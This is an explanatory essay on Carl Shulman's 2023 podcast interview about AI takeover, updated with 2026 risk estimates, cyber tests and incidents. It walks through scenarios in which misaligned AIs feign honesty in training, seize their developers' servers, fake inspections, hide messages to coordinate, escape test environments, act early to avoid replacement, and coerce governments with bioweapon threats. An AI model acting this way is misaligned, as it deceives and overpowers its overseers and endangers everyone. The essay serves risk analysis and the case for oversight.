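# Carl Shulman on AI takeover, biological and cyber risk: the Dwarkesh Podcast interview of June 2023

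## The interview, its premises and Shulman's odds of takeover

In June 2023 Dwarkesh Patel released an interview of almost six hours with Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies global catastrophes and the future of artificial intelligence. It appeared in two parts on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which was then also called The Lunar Society. Part 1 covered how AI progress might speed up. Part 2, which followed on 26 June, covered how AI systems could overthrow human governments and why Shulman thought they probably would not.

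Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Few people outside those circles knew of him. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Patel said that many former guests had traced their biggest ideas to Shulman, and that the interview was only Shulman's second podcast.

Shulman had kept quiet about takeover partly on purpose. He told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that he had worried a vivid account of what AI could do for an army might encourage people who see only the contest between states to race for it. By 2023 he thought silence no longer helped much, because very capable AI looked close and politicians were already debating it. He also thought vagueness had become dangerous, because leaders who believe that caution means giving up only some chatbots will not be ready when the military advantages appear.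 He wanted governments to agree on safety rules before then. He has since discussed AI at similar length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

### Two premises from Part 1

The first premise is an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast, self-reinforcing progress once AI does most AI research. Shulman argued for it by comparing the inputs to research with its outputs. He said that while the computing power a dollar buys rose a million-fold, the labour needed to keep up the gains rose 18-fold. A million-fold rise is about twenty doublings and an 18-fold rise is a little over four, so each doubling of labour yielded between four and five doublings of computing power per dollar.

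Unlike human researchers, AI researchers increase in number with computing, because twice the computing can run twice as many copies. On those historical figures, the next doubling of computing needs only about 16% more labour, while the available labour has doubled, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last.

Shulman expected the early gains to come from software, because a better algorithm runs at once on every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. He estimated the doubling time for software progress at about eight months in 2023 and thought AI help could cut it to four, then two, then one, until the gains ran out.

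Patel doubted that the sheer amount of labour mattered most. He thought a few exceptional people, such as Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, were responsible for many of the breakthroughs, and that the slowest step limits overall progress. Shulman saw a lot of truth in this, but answered that stronger bottlenecks mean more of the benefit comes late, when AI can do nearly the whole job. On this view, the intelligence explosion would be delayed but could still happen. The premise would fail if AI remained unable to do some necessary step, or if another input ran short. Shulman acknowledged the second possibility.

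The second premise is that the change would spread from servers into the physical world. In 2023 factories made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, while the car industry made more than 60 million cars. Shulman reckoned that the same output by mass would come to about a billion human-sized robots a year. The arithmetic is correct, since 60 million cars at roughly 1.5 tonnes each weigh as much as a billion robots of 90 kilograms. His precedent for converting car factories was the conversion of American industry in the Second World War. Until there were enough robots, people would do the physical work, with an AI instructing them through a headset.

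How fast the robots could then multiply depends on how long a set of robots and factories takes to build another like it. Shulman noted that doubling every year would raise capital costs perhaps tenfold, because the industry would have to recover most of a factory's price in the first year instead of spreading it over about ten, as firms normally do. He thought mass production, better designs and the disappearance of wages could save about as much, and concluded that the doubling time would start below a year and fall to several months.

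For example, a stock of one billion robots that doubles every six months would reach four billion after a year and 16 billion after two years, about twice the number of people alive. If doubling took a year, reaching 16 billion would take four years. The assumption that costs are offset is the weakest step, since no industry has ever grown this way, but the conclusion holds even if that assumption is off by a fairly large amount.

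### Why training might produce conditional honesty

Fast growth threatens governments only if the AIs have the wrong motives. An AI is misaligned when its motives differ from those its developers intended, even if it behaves well when watched. Alignment is the work of giving AIs the intended motives, or the state of having them.

Ordinary training can produce misalignment. What a neural network does depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that can be copied like any file. Gradient descent, the training procedure, adjusts the weights in small steps towards outputs that score better, regardless of the motive behind those outputs. Shulman described several motives that would lead to good behaviour in training. One AI might want high scores for their own sake, another might want to keep its present tendencies from being altered, and a third might have some large goal in the world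 and see that misbehaving now would get that goal trained away.

He compared the result to King Lear, an example he credited to Holden Karnofsky, a colleague from Open Philanthropy. Lear hands his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him most. They had been kind because he had power over them, and they treat him badly once he cannot take the kingdom back. With AI, Lear's abdication corresponds to the moment when people lose hard power, the physical ability to overrule someone, for instance by switching off servers or commanding armed forces.

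Mistakes in scoring make the problem worse. Shulman's example was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a losing door and offers the contestant a switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but many people are sure the odds are even, and a rater who thinks so will mark down the right answer. Raters also mark down true answers about their religion or politics when they dislike them. In these cases an AI that is always honest loses points to one that is honest only where people could catch it lying, so gradient descent favours the second.

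This shows how conditional honesty could arise, but not that it must. Shulman thought developers could expose and train away a good deal of it.

### Why he described scenarios at all

Many arguments about takeover claim only that a much smarter opponent would find some way to win, which Shulman thought left a gap. He told Patel that if an event is likely, it should not be hard to sketch several rough ways it could happen, much as one might draw samples from a probability distribution.

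Patel answered with an objection he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, an earlier guest and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, might make. A strong chess program will almost certainly beat you, but you cannot predict its moves. If you could, you would play as well as the program.

Shulman replied that chess players can still say a lot about how the game will be lost. Strong players build up a better position and later convert it into captures. Similarly, an observer who doesn't know which software flaw an AI would exploit, or the DNA sequence of a new pathogen, can still ask what hacking, control of robots and bargaining with human factions would each achieve. He proposed assuming that the AI would be at least as politically skilled as effective human politicians.

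The reply is convincing, but it supports only a limited conclusion. If nobody could produce a plausible outline, that would be strong evidence against a high probability of takeover. A good outline mostly removes that objection, because people can write coherent outlines of many things that never happen. The scenarios in Part 2 therefore need separate support for each step.

### What counts as takeover, and what the alternative looks like

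Shulman used "AI takeover" to mean AI systems overthrowing the world's governments by force or fraud. He excluded futures in which people freely decide that AIs are persons too and share power with them, and futures in which most of the population consists of genetically altered people or human minds running as software. He favoured giving AIs moral consideration over time, and did not want a civilisation that treats most of its intelligent members as property.

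Patel asked how humans could matter in such a world, when purely artificial minds would be so much more powerful. Shulman thought people could be safe without being individually powerful. Many people today could not win a fight, let alone hold off an army, but institutions protect them. With aligned AI, each person could have delegates that really work for them. These might act as lawyers in a legal system too complex for any human to follow, guard against financial scams far cleverer than today's, or work out which vote best serves the person's interests.

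Patel thought this sounded like the way people treat endangered species, kindly and at some expense, but from above. Shulman answered that the motivation is different, because conservation does not aim at what the animals want. Wild animals want to avoid starving and to find mates easily, and conservationists generally don't help them do either. A delegate is closer to an honest legal guardian, or to the advisers of a president who has the final say over science policy without understanding most of the science.

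Patel pressed him with the harder comparison of explaining a negotiation to a chimpanzee. Shulman replied that people can already understand most of what they care about, such as whether humanity survives, how crowded a society is or how satisfied its members are. He said an AI that wants to help can report on those things and act on the answer, even if no one can understand the underlying mechanisms.

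That is a good reply to the objection that such a life would be like living in a zoo. But it depends on alignment having succeeded, so it is no evidence of how likely the delegates are to be loyal. People would also depend on advisers whose work they could not check in detail, and a fault in the advisers' motives would matter more as the world grew more complicated.

### The odds

Shulman put the odds of an AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%. At that time he hoped there would be 40 or 50 years to build up a research field and prepare governments, but there were only about 15. He divides the remaining 75 to 80% roughly equally between reasonable precautions working in advance and a last-minute rescue with AI help.

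The number is for takeover, not extinction, though he told Patel that a takeover would bring a big chance of everyone being killed. He contrasted it with Yudkowsky's view, which he described as a 95%, 98% or higher chance that AI would kill people in a takeover. Yudkowsky doubts that current methods could reveal or fix an AI's real motives in time. Shulman said that estimates of AI disaster were lower on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, at a few percent or less. He also cited surveys of AI researchers in which close to half gave around a 10% chance or more of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, and the median estimate was 5%.

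These figures are for somewhat different events, and as Shulman pointed out, a survey's wording can shift its answers a lot. Even so, his estimate was well above the typical expert's and far below Yudkowsky's.

### Markets, forecasters and economists

Near the end of Part 2, Patel asked why so many people in three groups had not noticed all this when they should have.

One group was investors. If they expected either enormous growth or the end of the world, real (after-inflation) interest rates should already be high. People who expect to be very rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. The second group was forecasters on Metaculus. Patel called them superforecasters, which is too generous, because the word normally means people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and anyone can join Metaculus. The last group was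 economists, who usually expect bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth.

Shulman said that the Metaculus users disagreed with him about disaster but not really about timing, since some of their dates for human-level AI were, in his view, shockingly soon. He said that economists' own standard growth models commonly predict explosive growth when they include AI, and that few economists had combined those models with measured rates of AI progress. A report by Tom Davidson at Open Philanthropy attempted to do so. The dispute with economists raises the same issue as Patel's earlier question about Sutskever: whether some input that growth needs will be hard to automate.

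Shulman partly conceded the objection from markets. If investors shared his view, AI companies would make up a large share of the value of the world's investments, and in 2023 they did not. He accepted that his position contradicts the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what is known, but argued that the market was still catching up. In the 2010s he and others had worked out which firms would gain from an AI boom, including the chip designer Nvidia, the chip maker TSMC and its supplier ASML, and those picks had beaten the market. He expected the value of AI firms to rise first and interest rates to follow.

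Beating the market is some evidence that investors had underrated AI, but only weak evidence for an explosion, because an ordinary technology boom would have enriched the same companies. Even being completely right about growth would not settle the odds of takeover, since the same boom could come with loyal or disloyal AIs.

### Estimates in 2026

Shulman predicted that more people would come to share his view as AI advanced. Some prominent estimates from 2026 are close to his, and one is much more alarming.

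Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI, gave his figures in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He put a 50% chance on AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He gave a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity, given companies' current safety efforts, and a 50% chance if companies made no effort beyond normal business incentives. If humanity survives that point, he saw a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its future, which adds 24 percentage points overall. Those 24 points include partly misaligned AIs as well as human dictators and wars, so his figure for takeover in Shulman's sense would be above 20%.

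The alarming estimate comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called it something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would slow development down. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

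A week later Christiano spoke on Patel's podcast as a private citizen. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI takeover over the next year alone looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He gave perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, listed among Christiano's reasons the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

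Shulman's estimate of one in four or one in five had no deadline, so Christiano's 10% for a single year is already 40 to 50% of it. Their definitions differ a little. Christiano means a world in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control and a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one facing the US military. This need not involve a violent overthrow. Most of the gap between the estimates, however, comes from timing. Christiano thinks superintelligence may arrive before developers can secure their systems against theft, and so before they can risk slowing down. He wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they can secure their systems. Constantin reports that he admits this view is not widely held.

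## Late takeover: hacked servers, hidden control and robot armies

Shulman's main scenario begins with computer security. He told Patel that an AI piloting armed robots or holding territory would already have done many things its developers forbid. If people had been able to see and score those actions, gradient descent would have trained the AI not to take them. So human control must have failed before any robots shoot at people. Shulman therefore thought people should watch the software on the servers.

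Every means of controlling an AI runs on the servers. Some programs adjust the network's weights in response to feedback. Others examine its internals or stop it from acting on the internet without approval from a person or an automated check. Even a neural lie detector, which is meant to show from a model's internals whether it believes what it says, would be a program on a computer. An AI in charge of the servers could therefore change its training and fake the results of any inspection.

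Shulman described two ways developers could lose control of their servers. An AI might break into the machines it runs on, or, if developers use it to write the next generation of AI software, it might leave weaknesses there to exploit later. Patel found the planted weakness easier to believe once he remembered that, in Shulman's account, AI does much of the research. Shulman added that the risk becomes large at about the time AI can take over that work.

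The scenario also requires the AIs to act together, because many safety schemes use one AI to police another, and a single loyal AI could raise the alarm. Shulman assumed that the same training had given all of them a motive to take over, and that they would move at the same moment. This is plausible for copies of one model, which have the same weights and therefore largely the same motives, but less so for models from different companies.

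### Control that nobody notices

In Shulman's scenario, people see nothing wrong after AIs hack the servers. He compared this to a Potemkin village, a false front meant to reassure visitors. Companies get good reports on alignment, researchers make progress against disease, and governments believe they are keeping up with their rivals. He thought the decisive loss might come at this early stage, long before any violence.

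Patel pictured an AI escaping from a computer with no outside connection. Shulman pointed out that developers had already connected their AIs to the internet, and that his scenario didn't require an escape. An AI that copies its weights elsewhere can act without supervision, but it has to find new machines and avoid pursuit. If it instead secretly controls the servers it already uses, it can stay there while people supply electricity, chips and money.

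The size of the models is another reason for the AIs to stay where they are. Patel doubted that a model with trillions of parameters could hide on a gaming computer. Shulman said that the weights would be cheap to store but expensive to run. A leading chip in 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so a model with 80 terabytes of weights would need 500 to 1,000 chips. Smaller models trained to imitate the large one would need fewer chips but would be somewhat less capable. Large server farms are also easy to identify. Shulman concluded that the AIs would be most vulnerable at the start, and so would probably begin in secret.

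At that stage the AIs would still lack hard power, because people could physically destroy the servers. In a late takeover, the AIs wait until humans have built a large robot industry that the AIs control. By Shulman's figures this industry could double within months, so the wait might be short. The wait ends when a government gives its largely automated military an order and the order has no effect.

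Waiting is also risky for the AIs, because people might discover the plot or replace them with a newer generation of AIs that has different aims. Shulman thought these risks could lead some AIs to act before the robots existed.

### Why anyone would build a robot army

Patel asked whether people would agree to this. Shulman pointed to distrust between the major powers. None of them would want AI to overthrow its government, but a country that stayed out of the industrial expansion would be helpless against one that joined it. A country one or two years ahead would have room to hold back. As others caught up, its leaders might decide that falling behind was the greater danger, the kind of thinking that has led to wars before.

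Even a country that built no army would be unsafe, because the AIs running its factories could use them to make weapons. Patel hoped that AI might help rivals verify each other's intentions. Shulman saw several ways it could, but said they would fail in this scenario because every AI that might do the checking is already disloyal.

Patel then objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one copy of "GPT-8" full access to all the robots. Shulman replied that AIs wouldn't need to be given access if they had designed the robots' software, because they could have made it vulnerable from the lowest level up, whatever permissions people thought they had set.

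Patel offered a human precedent. As he remembered it, Ken Thompson, one of the two developers of the Unix operating system, revealed on receiving the Turing Award that he had given himself access to every Unix machine. Thompson (1984) did not claim this in his lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a change to a compiler, the program that turns the code people write into the code machines run. The altered compiler would add a secret password to the Unix login program and add the alteration to new versions of itself, leaving no trace in the code that people read. If someone installed this compiler and used it to build the login program, Thompson wrote, he could log into that system as any user.

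According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes on the lecture, Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack within his organization. Someone there noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the backdoor while investigating.

The corrected story still supports Shulman's reply. Thompson concluded that you "can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and an industry that ran on software written by AIs would be relying on such code. But one stray byte exposed his backdoor, and AIs would have to avoid every mistake of that kind across a whole economy.

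Patel's last doubt was how the AIs would coordinate. Shulman said that encrypted messages are hard to prevent, and that AIs could also leave each other hints, meaningless to human readers, in ordinary documents, though statistical analysis might catch some of them. Once they controlled the servers, they could communicate directly. Patel thought this was one of the more straightforward parts of the scenario, which is true once the AIs have the servers. Before that, they would have to agree on when to act while developers were still watching and retraining them.

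### The race and the case for government limits

The same pressure applies to companies. Shulman thought the worst case was having several firms within months of each other. Each could take a risk now and perhaps win an enormous prize, or hold back and watch a competitor take much the same risk. A cautious firm would lose its lead without making the world much safer. Since most of the harm would fall on people outside the firms, he wanted governments to step in.

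Shulman imagined the United States and its allies adopting common rules that would bar any company from training a model much larger than earlier ones without a government safety inspection. Governments have some leverage because the supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated. He thought this leverage was valuable mainly because it made global regulation possible before any AI had misbehaved.

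Patel asked why anyone should expect governments to choose the right safety standards. Shulman agreed that they might well choose badly. Even under common rules, officials could cite future competitors as a reason to accept weaker standards than the danger required. He took some comfort that experts would not all be telling governments to relax. Of the three researchers who had shared a Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton was very worried by 2023, Yoshua Bengio somewhat less so, and Yann LeCun dismissive. An official who cared only about outpacing rivals could still choose to listen to LeCun, but Shulman hoped that research would narrow the disagreement in time.

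### When delay is worth it

Shulman said that, competition aside, there is no reason to go through an intelligence explosion in a few months instead of a couple of years. He thought a delay of one to three years would clearly be worth it if it could avert a 10% risk of catastrophe. People would use the time to secure the servers and check the AIs' work.

A rough calculation supports him. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of everyone dying amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so even if advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a three-year delay would result in about 180 million. The comparison assumes that a takeover would kill everyone and that the delay would remove the whole risk. If the delay removed only a fifth of the risk, it would prevent about as many expected deaths as it caused.

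Rivals will accept a delay only if they believe in the danger, and it is hard to prove a risk that probably won't happen. Shulman compared this to climate change, where scientists took decades to reach a firm consensus that some politicians still resist. He therefore favoured experiments to show whether AIs cheat or drop a friendly manner when they get a chance to control their own rewards. If researchers could read the thoughts of "GPT-6" and found that it was planning to take over the world, governments would have a much better basis for an agreement.

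Such evidence would make each government want more safety for itself and give it more reason to think the other side was sincere. Patel connected this to the theory that wars often start when one side wrongly thinks the other is bluffing. A government that has seen the same evidence as its rival has little reason to think the rival is bluffing about its fear of AI.

Shulman expected a problem to arise later, as safety work succeeded. The AIs' bad behaviour might disappear from most tests and turn up only occasionally in a new one. When the remaining risk falls to 1% or 0.1%, he said, people round it to zero and go ahead. By the same rough arithmetic, a 1% chance of everyone dying amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die worldwide in a year. If one country habitually goes ahead below some level of risk, the others have less reason to wait.

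He also saw forces working the other way. A delay gives rivals time to set up mutual inspections and then cooperate step by step, each continuing only while the other does. That is easier to sustain than a single decision in which either side could gain by cheating.

### What AI could do to a network in 2026

Models named GPT-6 now exist, and there is strong new evidence about their ability to break into networks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security review and nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

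GPT-6.2 Astra compromised AISI's Zero Energy network without human help in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both models formed hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that no model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

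Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several conditions of the test. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. No security team was watching or responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though it gave them no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users.

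The safeguards are a real obstacle to a criminal using the public version, but they may do less to stop the misaligned AI in Shulman's scenario. Such an AI would not share a well-trained model's reluctance to hack, although outside filters and monitors might still stop it. The extra access also makes the test more relevant to his scenario, because an AI working inside its developer's systems already has some access.

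The bigger gap is that AISI's tests had no defenders, so they did not show whether the models could avoid detection. In a late takeover, AIs would have to stay hidden for months or years. The security firm Irregular did test evasion and found almost no progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of evasion tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while success at finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%.

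Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's later result suggests otherwise, though the two organisations used different targets. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models. It called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than the test measured.

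This is good evidence that AIs are acquiring the ability Shulman's first step requires. It does not show whether they could take over a leading laboratory's servers and keep control while skilled people looked for intruders.

### Agents that left their test environments

Some models have already accessed systems their developers never meant them to. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its models had escaped a closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. GPT-6 Astra was not involved. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, but they did not escape in the same sense, because the company had mistakenly given them internet access.

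Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of the models got in by basic means, so many of these incidents reflect weak precautions more than superhuman skill.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and tightened its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that new automated tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the training run or test.

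Then, on 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October. Later that month, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026), the company said its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training.

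The failed kill switch supports Shulman's warning that software controls can fail when people need them. But the companies found out about these incidents, and OpenAI stopped its training, so these were not cases of hidden control. This is somewhat reassuring, though nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed.

It is unclear from the incidents why the models acted as they did. A model trying to complete a hacking exercise may treat the limits of the test as one more obstacle, and from outside it could look just like a model whose goal was to escape supervision. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but Fortune noted research, including some by Anthropic, showing that this text does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in this text.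 So researchers still lack the evidence of intent that Shulman most wanted governments to have.

### Proposals to slow down

The companies have moved some way towards Shulman's position, even without proof of motive. In June 2026 Anthropic warned about AIs that improve themselves and called for a global pause in AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

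In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September during its pause, the company proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

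This resembles the inspection Shulman proposed before large training runs, but he wanted governments to impose it. The American review process that Axios described in August was voluntary, and the government had not published its details. A company that writes its own safety case still faces pressure from competitors, which is why Shulman wanted outside limits.

OpenAI's two pauses were also far shorter than the one to three years he thought would be justified, lasting less than a month in total. But they support his view that people respond more readily to visible failures than to arguments, since both followed incidents that OpenAI could not dismiss as theoretical.

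Western and Chinese officials are worried too. Martin reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned in June that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. China's top intelligence official has expressed similar concerns, but about American models. Shulman hoped that shared evidence would make rivals more willing to cooperate. But evidence that AI is a powerful weapon can have the opposite effect, because it gives each side a reason to fear the other's models more than its own.

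## Early takeover: bioweapon threats, bargains and human allies

Some disloyal AIs might attempt an early takeover, acting openly before a robot industry exists, because they risk being discovered or replaced. A model whose successor will have different aims gains nothing from a takeover after its own retirement, so it may prefer to try now, even with a lower chance of success.

At that stage the AIs would have enormous mental capacity but almost no equipment, so Shulman expected them to start with methods that depend more on knowledge than on physical resources. He expected an intelligence explosion to start with software for the same reason. His simplest example was theft. North Korea already steals cryptocurrency to raise revenue, and he considered its hackers far weaker than those of the United States or China.

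Patel objected that the financial system is full of delays, regulations and steps that need a physical person. Shulman agreed that nobody could build a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars. But he said an AI could use the money to pay people, including criminals, to do jobs without knowing who had really hired them. These workers would still not stop a government from bombing a data centre.

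### Holding governments off

Shulman thought biological weapons could give an AI the bargaining position of a nuclear superpower, because it could threaten to kill most of humanity. He said they depend less on heavy industry than any other weapon of mass destruction. A government that discovered the AI's plot and wanted to destroy the servers would first have to decide whether it was willing to lose most of its own citizens and most people in other countries.

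Patel asked whether governments would rather let most of their people die than lose all power to an AI, since the threat itself would show that the AI meant to take over. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and an uncertain future. They could hope to catch up later, or accept a promise of good treatment that might even be true. He didn't think the threat would be enough for the AI to take over the world, but he thought it could deter people from much of what they might otherwise do.

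He also described how the AI could divide people. If the AI had protection against its own weapon, it could offer that protection to those who surrendered. Each person or state would then have a reason to give in, even if everyone would be better off resisting together.

Shulman's reply to Patel is stronger for the AI's first demand, that people leave its servers alone, than for later ones, such as building it a robot industry. Nuclear weapons have been good at deterring direct attacks on the countries that own them, but much less effective at making other countries obey. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had them. The first demand only requires people to hold back, while building a robot industry would take years of work, during which people could stall, cheat or prepare a counterattack.

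### What assessments of biological risk have tested

RAND, an American research institute, studied in 2025 whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. The team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, however, although isolated communities would be a major obstacle to killing everyone.

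Vermeer's team found that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim to do so, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

Shulman's scenario requires much less killing than that. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argued in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone, because they only have to break the will or the ability to resist. It gave the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million people that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, or about one person in 8,000.

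The general point is right, but the example applies less well to an AI than it seems to. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers also died in the five days of fighting, and the Germans had an army in the country, ready to occupy it. An AI attempting an early takeover would have no army of its own.

Most official concern in 2026 is about people who use AI to build weapons. In October Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said AI could help make destructive bioweapons but had not yet done so. He also worried that AI could make fairly unsophisticated attackers more capable, according to Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report similarly found that AI lowers some of the barriers, but that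 the effect on real-world risk is very uncertain because practical obstacles remain.

SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates biological risks from AI, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) places the model far above the median human expert on knowledge tests, but finds no distinct step up from earlier models. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a review by Turner (2026), mainly examines how much such scores show about danger outside the test.

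Some evidence also comes from actual use. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic flagged five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its Claude models for biological work with potential weapons applications. Anthropic did not claim those people meant harm.

These findings matter for Shulman's argument because an AI that planned to threaten governments would need the same knowledge as a human attacker. It would also have to get a real weapon without its developers noticing, convince governments that the weapon worked, and survive their response. None of these assessments tested whether an AI could do these things. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* notes that work on AI and biological risk has focused largely on deliberate misuse by people.

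MI5 has at least begun to consider the danger from AI itself. iNFOnews.ca's *MI5 chief says China is a daily threat to UK security* (2025) quotes its chief, McCallum, as saying that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. There is good evidence that models are gaining the relevant knowledge, but almost none about whether an AI could use it to coerce a state.

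### Offers and threats to leaders

An AI could also bargain with governments. Shulman pointed out that the distrust that might lead the great powers to neglect safety would also make countries that were behind in AI desperate to catch up. If the United States and its allies were ahead, disloyal AIs could copy their weights to other machines and approach North Korea, Russia or China. They would ask for control of workers, server farms and factories, and offer in return the most advanced technology, which he thought might be worth as much as the rest of the planet. To build trust, the AIs could first hand over something whose benefits the country could check at once.

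Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He could more easily imagine an AI pretending to be a human group, such as Japanese gangsters whom Amazon had refused to rent servers to. Shulman answered that the AIs would have plenty of arguments. They could say that they had never elected the officials who governed them, that they had nothing against humanity, that treating their partners well afterwards would require little sacrifice, and that if one government refused, another might accept.

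That last argument is the strongest, because a single acceptance might be enough. But a useful partner must have something to give. North Korea could offer workers and secrecy but has few advanced chips, while the countries with the most chips have the most to lose. A government that accepted would also risk attack by all the others if they found out.

Shulman thought AIs could also pressure leaders personally. AIs that had broken into phones and government networks would know leaders' secrets and locations. With stolen money and hired criminals, they could threaten to kill a president who refused to cooperate. This might work on someone willing to sacrifice the country but not themselves. But most governments have a line of succession, and a public threat could unite a country against the AIs.

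Patel cited Lyndon Johnson to show how far even a human persuader can get. Johnson spent decades convincing conservative southern politicians that he was on their side, then as president signed the civil rights laws they had fought. When Patel suggested that AI propaganda could destroy a country's morale, Shulman replied that people resist persuasion quite well and that propaganda would be one tool among many.

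### Making allies stronger

An AI needs fewer allies if it can make them stronger. Shulman's example was the American-led invasions of Iraq, in which he thought Iraq's losses were something like 100 times those of its attackers. He credited much of this to weapons that hit their targets. Better software could similarly improve aim and piloting before any new factories were built.

Shulman thought an AI might also find the nuclear weapons that countries hide on submarines and missile trucks so that enemies can't destroy them. If it could locate them from sensor data, its allies could strike first and leave their rivals unable to retaliate. Cyber attacks could disable other forces at the same time. Once those allies were too dangerous to attack, they could build up the robot industry on their own territory.

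This would hugely change the balance of power, but it would require good sensors in the right places, because software can interpret a faint signal from a submarine only if an instrument has picked it up. The attacker would also have to find nearly every weapon, because a single surviving missile submarine can destroy many cities.

### Cortés and his allies

Shulman supported the idea of human allies with a comparison to the conquistadors, the Spanish soldiers who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. He attributed the comparison to an unnamed OpenAI employee. It matches one in Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), written before he joined OpenAI.

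Kokotajlo argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with only modest advantages in technology and cunning. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. In the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor, and governed through him and later through other local rulers.

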